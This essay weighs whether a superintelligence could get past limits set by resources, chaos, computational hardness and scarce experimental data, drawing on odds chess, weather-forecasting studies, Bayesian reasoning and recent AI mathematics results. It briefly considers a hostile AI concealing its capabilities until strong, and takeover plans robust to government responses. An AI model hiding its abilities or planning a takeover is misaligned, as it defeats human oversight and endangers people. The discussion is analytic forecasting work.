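In chess both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and neither side can gain new pieces except by promoting a pawn. titotal accepts that many differences between chess and the real world favour the more intelligent side, which could keep secrets, choose among far more strategies, develop new technology or persuade people to change sides. But the difference in resources could also be much larger than a queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they would have the world's armies and the AI would still depend on them for electricity and computers. A commenter replied that whether people discover it early also depends on intelligence, because a capable AI would not reveal itself while it was weak. Both points are reasonable, and chess can't settle the disagreement because its players don't choose when the game starts.

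The effect of time is equally uncertain. A chess program has to wait for its opponent to move, while a fast machine outside chess could do a great deal before anyone responded. But people don't have to make every important decision at blitz speed. A government or company that can take weeks over a decision, and refuse to act until it understands a proposal, is more like the players in Jerusalem. Rules that slow down important decisions might therefore reduce the advantage of a machine that relied on human error, provided the machine could not act without those decisions.

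Practice matters too. By December 2025 the odds programs had played more than a million games, about 698,000 of them at queen odds. Their developers also spent two years changing the networks, search methods and settings. The best early versions lost to grandmasters at knight odds. A machine in a conflict with people might get only one attempt, although it could prepare by studying records of human behaviour or running simulations. The people opposing it would also have little practice, whereas Xiong could lose on his first day and play again later.

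Chess games played at odds are most relevant to forecasts about contests between people and machines. Leela makes up for missing pieces by getting its opponents to make mistakes, such as misjudging a position when they are short of time. A medical researcher who is short of laboratories or patients can't make up for them this way, because a tumour doesn't make decisions. Leela's success without a rook is therefore good evidence that skill can overcome a large disadvantage against fallible opponents, but very weak evidence that a superintelligence could cure cancer with fewer experiments.

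## What no amount of intelligence can predict or compute

The chess engine Leela can win without a rook because its human opponents make mistakes. But even a machine that made no mistakes and had excellent instruments might be unable to measure the present precisely enough to predict the future, or to finish a calculation in any reasonable time. More intelligence would help little with either problem. These limits are real, and sceptics cite them against the boldest claims for superintelligence, but they affect fewer claims than sceptics often suppose.

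### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so long forecasts fail. Jeffrey Heninger's pinball calculation for AI Impacts shows how quickly this can happen. Heninger reduces the machine to three round discs at the corners of a triangle, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. The ball moves at a constant speed on a flat, frictionless board and leaves each disc at the same angle at which it arrived.

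Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit the first disc at slightly different points, where its curved surface faces in slightly different directions. For a disc of radius *R*, these directions differ by at least *d*/*R* (in radians), and the bounce doubles the difference. By the time the balls have crossed a gap of length *L* to the next disc, they are at least this far apart:

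2 × *L* × *d* / *R* = 2 × 5 × *d* / 2 = 5*d*

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the initial error is the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, 12 bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of the next disc could miss it completely. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely would make its velocity less certain.

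Better measurement extends the forecast only slightly. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely adds about four bounces, since 5^4.3 is roughly 1,000. Someone who knew the position to within a thousandth of a millimetre could predict about six bounces. Measuring it ten thousand times more precisely still, to within the width of an atom, would add about six more.

Outside forces also act on real systems. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not answer, cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make a molecule's path in a box of gas unpredictable after about 50 collisions. For ideal billiard balls, the gravity of people standing near the table is enough to make the paths unpredictable after six or seven collisions.

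*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes that chaos puts provable limits on "some particular abilities", however intelligent the predictor is, but it doesn't claim that chaos makes intelligence useless. Weather records show how often it rains in Paris in May, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next May. A superintelligence might find many statistical patterns that people have missed. But statistical predictions can fail too if the statistics change unpredictably.

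Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate over long periods. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but it is still not known whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny disturbances until they change what someone does.

### How people play pinball well

The same pinball calculation is weaker evidence about skill than about prediction. AI Impacts argues that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a consistently successful strategy, but it also explains how professionals score consistently. They catch the ball with a flipper, aim it at a high-scoring ramp, and wait for the ramp to return it to the flippers. This works because it keeps the ball away from the discs.

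Critics on LessWrong objected to this, and one pointed out that the conclusion about skill doesn't depend on the figure of 12 bounces. We would have learned just as little about the highest score a player could reach if the calculation had given 13 bounces, or 1,200. I think this objection succeeds, at least against pinball as an example of a low ceiling on performance.

Controlling a system also doesn't require predicting as far ahead as forecasting it. Instead of predicting every bounce from the start, a controller only has to predict as far as the next correction. Suppose a player could nudge the ball between bounces and see its position to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disc, the player would correct it, and the ball could go on bouncing between the discs indefinitely. Engineers use similar fast corrections to hold the turbulent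 plasma in a fusion reactor. Sometimes the controller doesn't need to observe anything. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

To control a chaotic system, a machine has to keep observing it and acting on it, and would soon lose control if it lost contact. The machine also needs some means of acting, which intelligence alone does not provide. Other people may be making corrections too. A small push that would eventually change the path of an undisturbed ball achieves little if someone keeps pushing the ball back.

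A planner can also choose a plan that works whatever the chaotic system does. People can't predict the weather ten years ahead, but they build roofs that will keep out the rain whenever it falls. If unpredictability made planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either. To show that chaos leaves a superintelligence little room to improve on people, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and the pinball calculation gives no reason to believe they have.

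### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is a good test of a supposed limit on prediction, because meteorologists have proposed a specific limit and researchers are trying to beat it. The usual view is that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

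If errors double every five days, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by another five days, with no fixed limit. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a limit. Errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to the large ones, so each halving adds less time than the one before. If the first halving added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, the total gain could never exceed eight days.

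Specialists call this faster growth of smaller errors the "butterfly effect". *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how it happens in detailed simulations. Tiny errors grow fastest in storms and scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. They then spread outwards in waves and grow to the size of whole weather systems. After about two weeks, they have affected even the largest weather patterns on the planet.

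Today's forecasts have not reached this limit. Their initial errors are large and grow in the ordinary way, not through the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would take over if initial errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. Better measurements and models can therefore still extend forecasts, and a superintelligence could presumably help with both.

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather instead of calculating the movement of air from equations, as physics-based models do. They now match or beat physics-based models on many measures for forecasts of up to about ten days, and run far faster. Vonich and Hakim used one of them, GraphCast, to test whether a forecast could stay accurate for longer if it started from a better description of the atmosphere.

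Vonich and Hakim took 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. For each one, they ran GraphCast, compared its forecast with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, comparing only the first two days at first and gradually extending the comparison to 14 days. The changes to the starting state were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. They cut the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average, and never by less than 77%. In 61 cases where the comparison covered 32 days, the forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

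These results don't show that forecasters can beat the two-week limit. To find the right starting states, Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather, which a real forecaster doesn't have. They claim only that such states exist, and say they have no way to find them in real time.

Even that claim is uncertain, because the changes might have corrected faults in GraphCast instead of errors in the description of the atmosphere. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its forecasts improved by at most 21%, at four days, when GraphCast's improved by 62%. Some of the difference has technical causes, such as that Pangu-Weather couldn't use all the adjusted information, but much of the gain seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

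A follow-up study makes this explanation more likely. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and made small changes to GraphCast, again using the weather that followed to choose them. Over ten days, this reduced the error by 76%, compared with 79% for changing the starting state. Because changing the model works about as well, the lower error doesn't show that the new starting state is closer to the truth. In another experiment, they made a separate set of changes to GraphCast for each day of the forecast, which reduced the error by 87%. A method this flexible could be fitting the model to a known answer. Vonich and Hakim say this experiment makes their earlier interpretation less certain, because they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and that kind of fitting begins.

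AI weather models can also misrepresent how small errors grow. *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so its forecasts gave the false impression that the atmosphere has no limit of predictability. In a 2026 study, Selz and Craig tested six AI models with the initial uncertainty reduced to a thousandth of its usual size. Some showed no rapid error growth. Others did, but only because of numerical noise, and in some cases the result depended on the type of computer chip.

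Newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts may have the same problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them and concluded that they reproduce the rapid early growth poorly. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single starting date and three of the models already had about as much small-scale variation as they could have. The fourth, NeuralGCM, failed most clearly.

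A model without the butterfly effect is a poor way to test whether that effect limits forecasts. Vonich and Hakim answer that their forecasts tracked the real weather, not just another run of the same model. They suggest that small errors may affect large weather patterns less than most meteorologists think. This could be true, but their forecasts are weak evidence for it because they relied on knowing the outcome.

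*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the defect and the models' accuracy to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The models learn the average effect of those processes but not how they amplify errors. The paper tests this explanation on a simple mathematical system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than models trained on the full data. The models trained on the full data behaved more like the true system, including in how quickly small errors grew.

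The researchers found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less conclusive because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period and can add an error at each one. The simple system is better evidence because the researchers could also vary which processes they gave the model.

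AI weather forecasting also gives a reason to distrust calculations of what is impossible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data would need about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models do it with about 40 years. The estimate was for a method that searches the records for a day almost identical to today and looks at what happened next. Neural networks instead learn general patterns, including from similar weather in other places. People had mistaken a limit on one method for a limit on every method that learns from data.

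Lorenz's limit is better supported, because it concerns the atmosphere rather than a particular forecasting method. No forecast made before the event has yet beaten it, though the exact number of days could change. Forecasters can still make useful predictions for later weeks if they give up daily detail. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. They report that the model roughly matches the leading physics-based system at ranges of two weeks to two months, and beats it on several measures in weeks five and six.

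### Problems that take too long to compute

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody can measure a system's starting state exactly. Other problems are hard even when all the information is available. For example, a salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 20 cities could compare every possible trip, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ of them, and each additional city multiplies that number.

Computer scientists use two classes to describe such problems. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, a computer can check a claim that a route is shorter than 1,000 km by adding up the distances, though finding such a route may be very difficult. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer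 scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

If P ≠ NP, no method can quickly solve every case of the hardest problems in NP, whether a person or a superintelligence invents it. Faster computers would help only a little. If the time needed doubles with each additional item, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, just as measuring a pinball 1,000 times more precisely makes only about four more bounces predictable.

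But P ≠ NP is a claim about the worst cases of a problem as it gets larger. It doesn't rule out a method that solves nearly all the cases people care about, finds answers within 1% of the best, or solves every case of practical size. The route problem is among the hardest in NP, yet a program called Concorde has found a provably shortest tour through 85,900 points from a chip-making task. It ruled out enormous numbers of routes without examining them one by one. *The Structure of Opacity* says that theorems about computational limits are consistent with a world made up entirely of tractable cases.

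Typical cases matter more in cryptography, where a code is useless if most of its keys are easy to find. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not guarantee that secure codes exist, because the hard cases might be rare. And an intruder can get the key to a secure code without computing it, by stealing it or tricking someone who has it.

The writer Gwern Branwen collects replies of this kind in his essay *Complexity no bar to AI*. A machine can accept an approximate answer, use a method that occasionally fails, or change the problem to an easier one. People face the same mathematical limits, so the limits don't rule out a machine that does better than people. A small advantage may also be enough to win a competition.

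Mathematicians have proved that the time needed for perfect play in chess grows exponentially as the board gets larger, yet Stockfish beats every human on the ordinary board without playing perfectly. *The Structure of Opacity* uses chess to suggest that there may be no compact substitute for Stockfish's search through future moves. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to imitate Stockfish's judgements without searching. The network remained weaker than Stockfish, though it reached a blitz rating of nearly 2900 on Lichess, which is high enough to beat almost everyone.

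### Forecasting people

A forecast about people can change what they do. If a respected analyst predicts that a share price will fall next month, investors may sell today. A poll that shows one candidate far ahead may persuade some of that candidate's supporters to stay home. A superintelligence could try to allow for these reactions, but it would then be predicting the combined effect of the event and its own forecast.

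Individual lives are hard to predict even when the people involved never hear the prediction. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a long-running American study of 4,242 families, which recorded nearly 13,000 variables between a child's birth and the age of nine. The organisers asked researchers to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. They gave the researchers the true outcomes for half of the families and withheld others to score the predictions.

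The score compared each team's errors with the errors from guessing the average for everyone. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no improvement on guessing the average. The best predictions from the 160 teams scored only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables did nearly as well.

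The teams all had the same data and used many different methods, so a slightly cleverer method probably wouldn't have done much better. But the challenge can't show whether the outcomes were unpredictable in principle or whether the study had failed to record things that mattered, such as a teacher's encouragement or a parent's illness. The teams also had only about 2,000 families to learn from, and their methods are now old. The results are evidence against the claim that enough intelligence can predict a person's future from whatever data happen to be available, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a machine could do so by collecting better data.

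In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think good forecasters are already close to the limit that chance imposes. An AI system has since won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament that people also enter.

The win is evidence against the view that machines could not compete with strong human forecasters. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because whoever finishes first among many entrants was probably lucky as well as skilled. Their prediction also depends on the size of the difference, which a tournament ranking doesn't measure.

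The difference is hard to measure. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, the best possible without more information, while one who says 60% will average 0.22. On questions like this, it would take about 340 independent results before the better forecaster's expected lead was twice its standard error. A fair test of the prediction would therefore need hundreds of questions, with the AI and a trained team answering the same ones at the same time.

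Even a small advantage could be valuable to someone who makes thousands of bets or decisions. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, a superintelligence would gain little power from forecasting elections and would have to influence them instead.

### Which claims the limits defeat

Chaos prevents a machine from foreseeing everything, however intelligent it is. It is also a reason to doubt any plan that depends on a long sequence of exact events with no chance to correct mistakes. Computational hardness means that, if P ≠ NP, no machine can always find the best solution quickly. The Fragile Families results are evidence that intelligence cannot make up for every shortage of data.

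A machine could be subject to all of these limits and still be far better than people at curing diseases or winning conflicts. A drug designer doesn't need to predict the path of every molecule in a patient's body, only to find a compound that works in most patients. If a takeover plan allowed for several responses, the planner might not need to know what every government would do. For either goal, these limits don't rule out that greater intelligence makes success more likely, or that it is necessary.

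Critics who cite these limits therefore need to give the same kind of explanation they ask of others. Saying a machine will fail "because of chaos" is no more informative than saying it will succeed "because of intelligence", unless the critic names a step that requires an impossible forecast or calculation and shows that the machine cannot avoid that step.

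## Discovery: what reasoning can do without new experiments

A machine may still have to collect data. The boldest claim about how little data a superintelligence would need comes from Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a moral. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might even guess the theory from a single frame showing how a blade of grass bends. If anything like this is true, experiments hold up discovery far less than Kelly and other critics of "thinkism" believe.

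Yudkowsky hedges the claim by saying that general relativity would be under consideration, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". Thinking of a theory is much easier than having good reason to believe it, so the strength of his claim depends on which he meant.

### What three frames contain

In 2023 titotal, who has a PhD in computational physics, worked through what the machine could learn. One frame rules out every world that could not have produced it, but infinitely many remain. If the apple has turned slightly by the second frame, marks near the middle of the red patch will have moved further than marks near its edge, and some will have disappeared on one side while others appeared on the other. A solid object turning in three dimensions would explain all this. With a third frame, the machine can detect that the apple's speed changes.

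Three frames give only one measurement of acceleration, so checking whether it stays constant takes at least four. Later frames add less and less, and titotal suggests that by frame 2,001 there is very little left to learn from watching the same apple.

The frames fit Newton's theory that masses attract each other, but they fit other theories equally well. The ground might exert a constant force on everything above it. Objects might have a hidden property, like electric charge, that draws them downwards. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up, or things might simply accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation also requires an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it, so it looks like the least simple of these explanations.

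A machine that guessed that masses attract each other would still not know how the force depends on distance. Over a fall of one metre, an inverse-square force toward the centre of the Earth grows by about one part in 3.2 million and an inverse-cube force by about one part in 2.1 million, a difference too small for any webcam to measure.

A second apple would make Newton's theory look worse, because the two apples would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their gravity would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. Going by titotal's estimate of its force, a gentle breeze would push on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between balls in 1798, but this took a deliberately designed experiment with a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to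 keep out draughts.

titotal illustrated the post with a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and invited readers to work out how a machine might get from them to general relativity. Both pictures turned out to be computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

### When more thought cannot change the odds

Bayes's rule gives the general principle behind titotal's examples. For two competing hypotheses, A and B:

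odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If both hypotheses predict the data equally well, it is 1, and the odds do not change.

Suppose a machine initially thinks Newton's theory is 100 times more likely than Einstein's. The two theories give practically the same probability to three frames of a falling apple, so the odds remain 100 to 1 however long the machine thinks about them. If it then learns something about the planet Mercury that is 10,000 times more probable under Einstein's theory, the odds become 100 to 1 in Einstein's favour.

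Yudkowsky accepts this principle. He writes that a bit of data carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. He argues that this limit is far higher than people imagine. A 640 by 480 pixel frame in full colour contains more than seven million bits, while a computer program that encodes a law of physics might take only a few thousand. But most of the bits in the frame describe the apple's skin and the light in the room, and would be the same under either theory of gravity. titotal compares this to taking a photograph using a 400-megapixel camera with the lens cap on.

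What a reasoner can conclude also depends on its priors, the odds it gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method that considers every hypothesis a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. In its usual form, each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its prior probability, so a theory whose program is ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely. A machine with such priors could dismiss countless contrived theories that fit the frames. But preferring simpler theories does little to favor general relativity here, because it takes longer to write down than Newton's theory, which itself takes longer than "things fall with constant acceleration".

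An ideal reasoner of this kind would have general relativity on its list of hypotheses before it saw any frames, because the list includes everything computable. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore true of that reasoner if it means only that the theory would be on the list, but the frames of the apple did not put it there. titotal's objection succeeds against the stronger reading, that the frames would give the machine good reason to believe the theory.

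The best defence of Yudkowsky's view is that real reasoners often do not know what their theories predict. Two theories may seem to fit the data equally well only because nobody has done the calculation, and in that case more thought can change which one looks more likely. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) a century. In November 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory accounted for the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this case in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their book, to argue that careful thinkers could tell Einstein was right before astronomers tested his theory on starlight during the 1919 eclipse. The case is a good example of learning more from old data, but that data came from generations of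 telescope observations.

New data also matter in *That Alien Message* itself. In the story, humans receive a picture from another universe as flickering stars, one bit per second for about a month and a half. After years of work they have two leading theories of what it shows and cannot choose between them. A second picture arrives ten years after the first and quickly settles the question, and they have to make major changes to their equations after a third. The scientists thought of the right kind of theory after one picture, which is Yudkowsky's point, but they needed the others to learn that it was right.

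### Getting more from each experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a fast-thinking machine would sometimes have to wait for results. They compare this to a grocery trip that takes two hours of riding a horse and one hour of shopping. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, and no car could cut it below an hour.

They then describe ways to spend less time on experiments. Like Anissimov, they expect a machine to find faster tests and run many in parallel. It might build equipment that speeds up the work, such as a bacterium that makes every drug to be tested. It might also design a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true, so that it doesn't have to test which one is.

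They also suggest combining many tests into one and using extra thinking to untangle the results. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. A better method is to give each compound a different ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures, the first containing every compound whose number has a 1 in first place, the second every compound with a 1 in second place, and so on. If the compounds do not interfere with one another, the mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's number are 1s, and the remaining digits are 0s. This method needs only ten tests, which can all run at once.

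This example also has limits that greater intelligence cannot remove. Nine tests would not be enough, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations. If the bacterium takes two days to grow, nobody can get the answer sooner.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people already think harder when experiments are expensive. Programmers can try a change in seconds, so they often write something that half works and fix what breaks. Engineers who build a space probe get few chances to correct it after launch, so they work hard to get it right beforehand. They also fit it with instruments they can control from Earth, in case someone thinks of a new experiment.

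Space probes are good evidence that careful thought can replace some trial and error. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units where another team expected metric ones. Better thinking could have caught that mistake without any new data. But engineers can design a probe that works the first time only because other people have already measured how metals, fuels and electronics behave. They also test the parts in vacuum chambers before launch. Space agencies send probes to other planets to collect data that nobody can get by reasoning alone.

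Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as an example of people removing a bottleneck. Its planners expected it to take 15 years, but it finished two years early because improved methods let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years. It still took 13 years, and some of the improvement came from better machines. They conclude that the need for data may slow an AI, but probably much less than people expect. They do not estimate how much less, and the amount seems to vary widely between fields.

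### Mathematics

The likelihood-ratio argument does not limit mathematics, because the axioms already settle most of the questions that mathematicians ask, and answering them requires no measurements. If thinking is the main bottleneck in any field, it should be in mathematics, and AI has improved at mathematics very quickly.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems with known answers, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% in September 2026, then solved the only problem that no AI had solved. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the test in between and the later version had 43 problems instead of 50, but these changes could not account for such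 a large rise.

Open problems are a harder test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing 722 manuscripts with an unreleased model's results on 372 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

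Many of these claims still need checking. Some manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had such a proof, the same share as in October. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

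A Lean proof can also establish something other than what the accompanying paper describes. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

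Mathematicians have looked most closely at a result on the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. It states that all the zeros whose position was in doubt have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved the weaker claim that none has a real part above 7/8. The proof has been checked in Lean, and number theorists have begun to explain how it works. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof rests on hidden connections between old concepts and introduces no new ones. It relies partly on techniques by Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, who have been among those studying it.

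On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean that he had written with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the next day. Volunteers had compiled the code and confirmed that its theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had then checked the proof. In an account reprinted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he chose the general approach and Claude then left him behind. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof.

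Many experts did not expect this so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include this one, before the end of the year.

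In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists accepted it on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*) that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, the proof was held up for three decades only by a shortage of people able to do the thinking, which would help explain how quickly AI produced it.

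The same proof shows how little we can learn about the physical world from mathematics alone. A proof that the equations of Yang–Mills theory are consistent could not have shown that nature follows them. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions matched experiments, and Witten does not expect the proof to change how they work.

Reasoning can also show that a supposed limit on reasoning doesn't exist. OpenAI's October announcement included a proposed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain hard problems. If it is correct, some calculations may be easier than computer scientists thought, although P ≠ NP could still be true.

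### Biology with data that already exist

People once imagined that a superintelligence could work out a protein's shape by thought alone. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Physics governs the folding, so a machine with unlimited computing power could in principle calculate the shape from the amino acid sequence. No one has enough computing power to do this calculation reliably for most proteins.

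AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, solved much of the problem by learning from measurements. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes how it works. Given a new sequence, the program searches databases for similar proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often requires a matching change at the other. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it has learned from known structures to predict each atom's position.

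Those known structures came from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. By 2021 they had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, and measuring a single one could take months or years. AlphaFold was tested in a 2020 competition on structures the entrants had not seen. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold became much less accurate when it could find fewer than about 30 related protein sequences.

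AlphaFold therefore supports both sides. Its designers found far more in the archive than anyone else had, as Yudkowsky would expect. But they needed the archive's old measurements to make up for a shortage of computing power, and nobody has obtained similar results by reasoning from physics alone.

It can be hard to tell how much an AI's discovery depends on other people's measurements. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped find a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). But a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If so, Claude began with the results of years of laboratory work. It may still have noticed something the group had missed, but checking this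 would require comparing its conclusions with what the group had told it.

A similar dispute surrounds the Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which the company denies. The dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but it does affect how much the proof shows about what a machine can achieve by reasoning, because that depends on what the machine had to start with.

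### Laboratories and patients

Biologists who need new measurements have to know how to make them, and good advice may not be enough. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both attempted a series of tasks that together model the steps of a virology project. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the core series, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

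The trial had so few successes that it could not have detected even a fairly large benefit. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The models date from mid-2025, and the progress in mathematics since then is a reason to expect better advice from newer ones. The trial is good evidence that access to those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It provides little evidence about what an expert could do with a better model, or about a machine that controls its own laboratory robots.

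In medicine, researchers must also wait for patients to respond to treatment. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, first to choose the protein the drug would act on and then to design the molecule. The company reports that it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a candidate ready for the final tests before human trials, and says this usually takes two and a half to four years.

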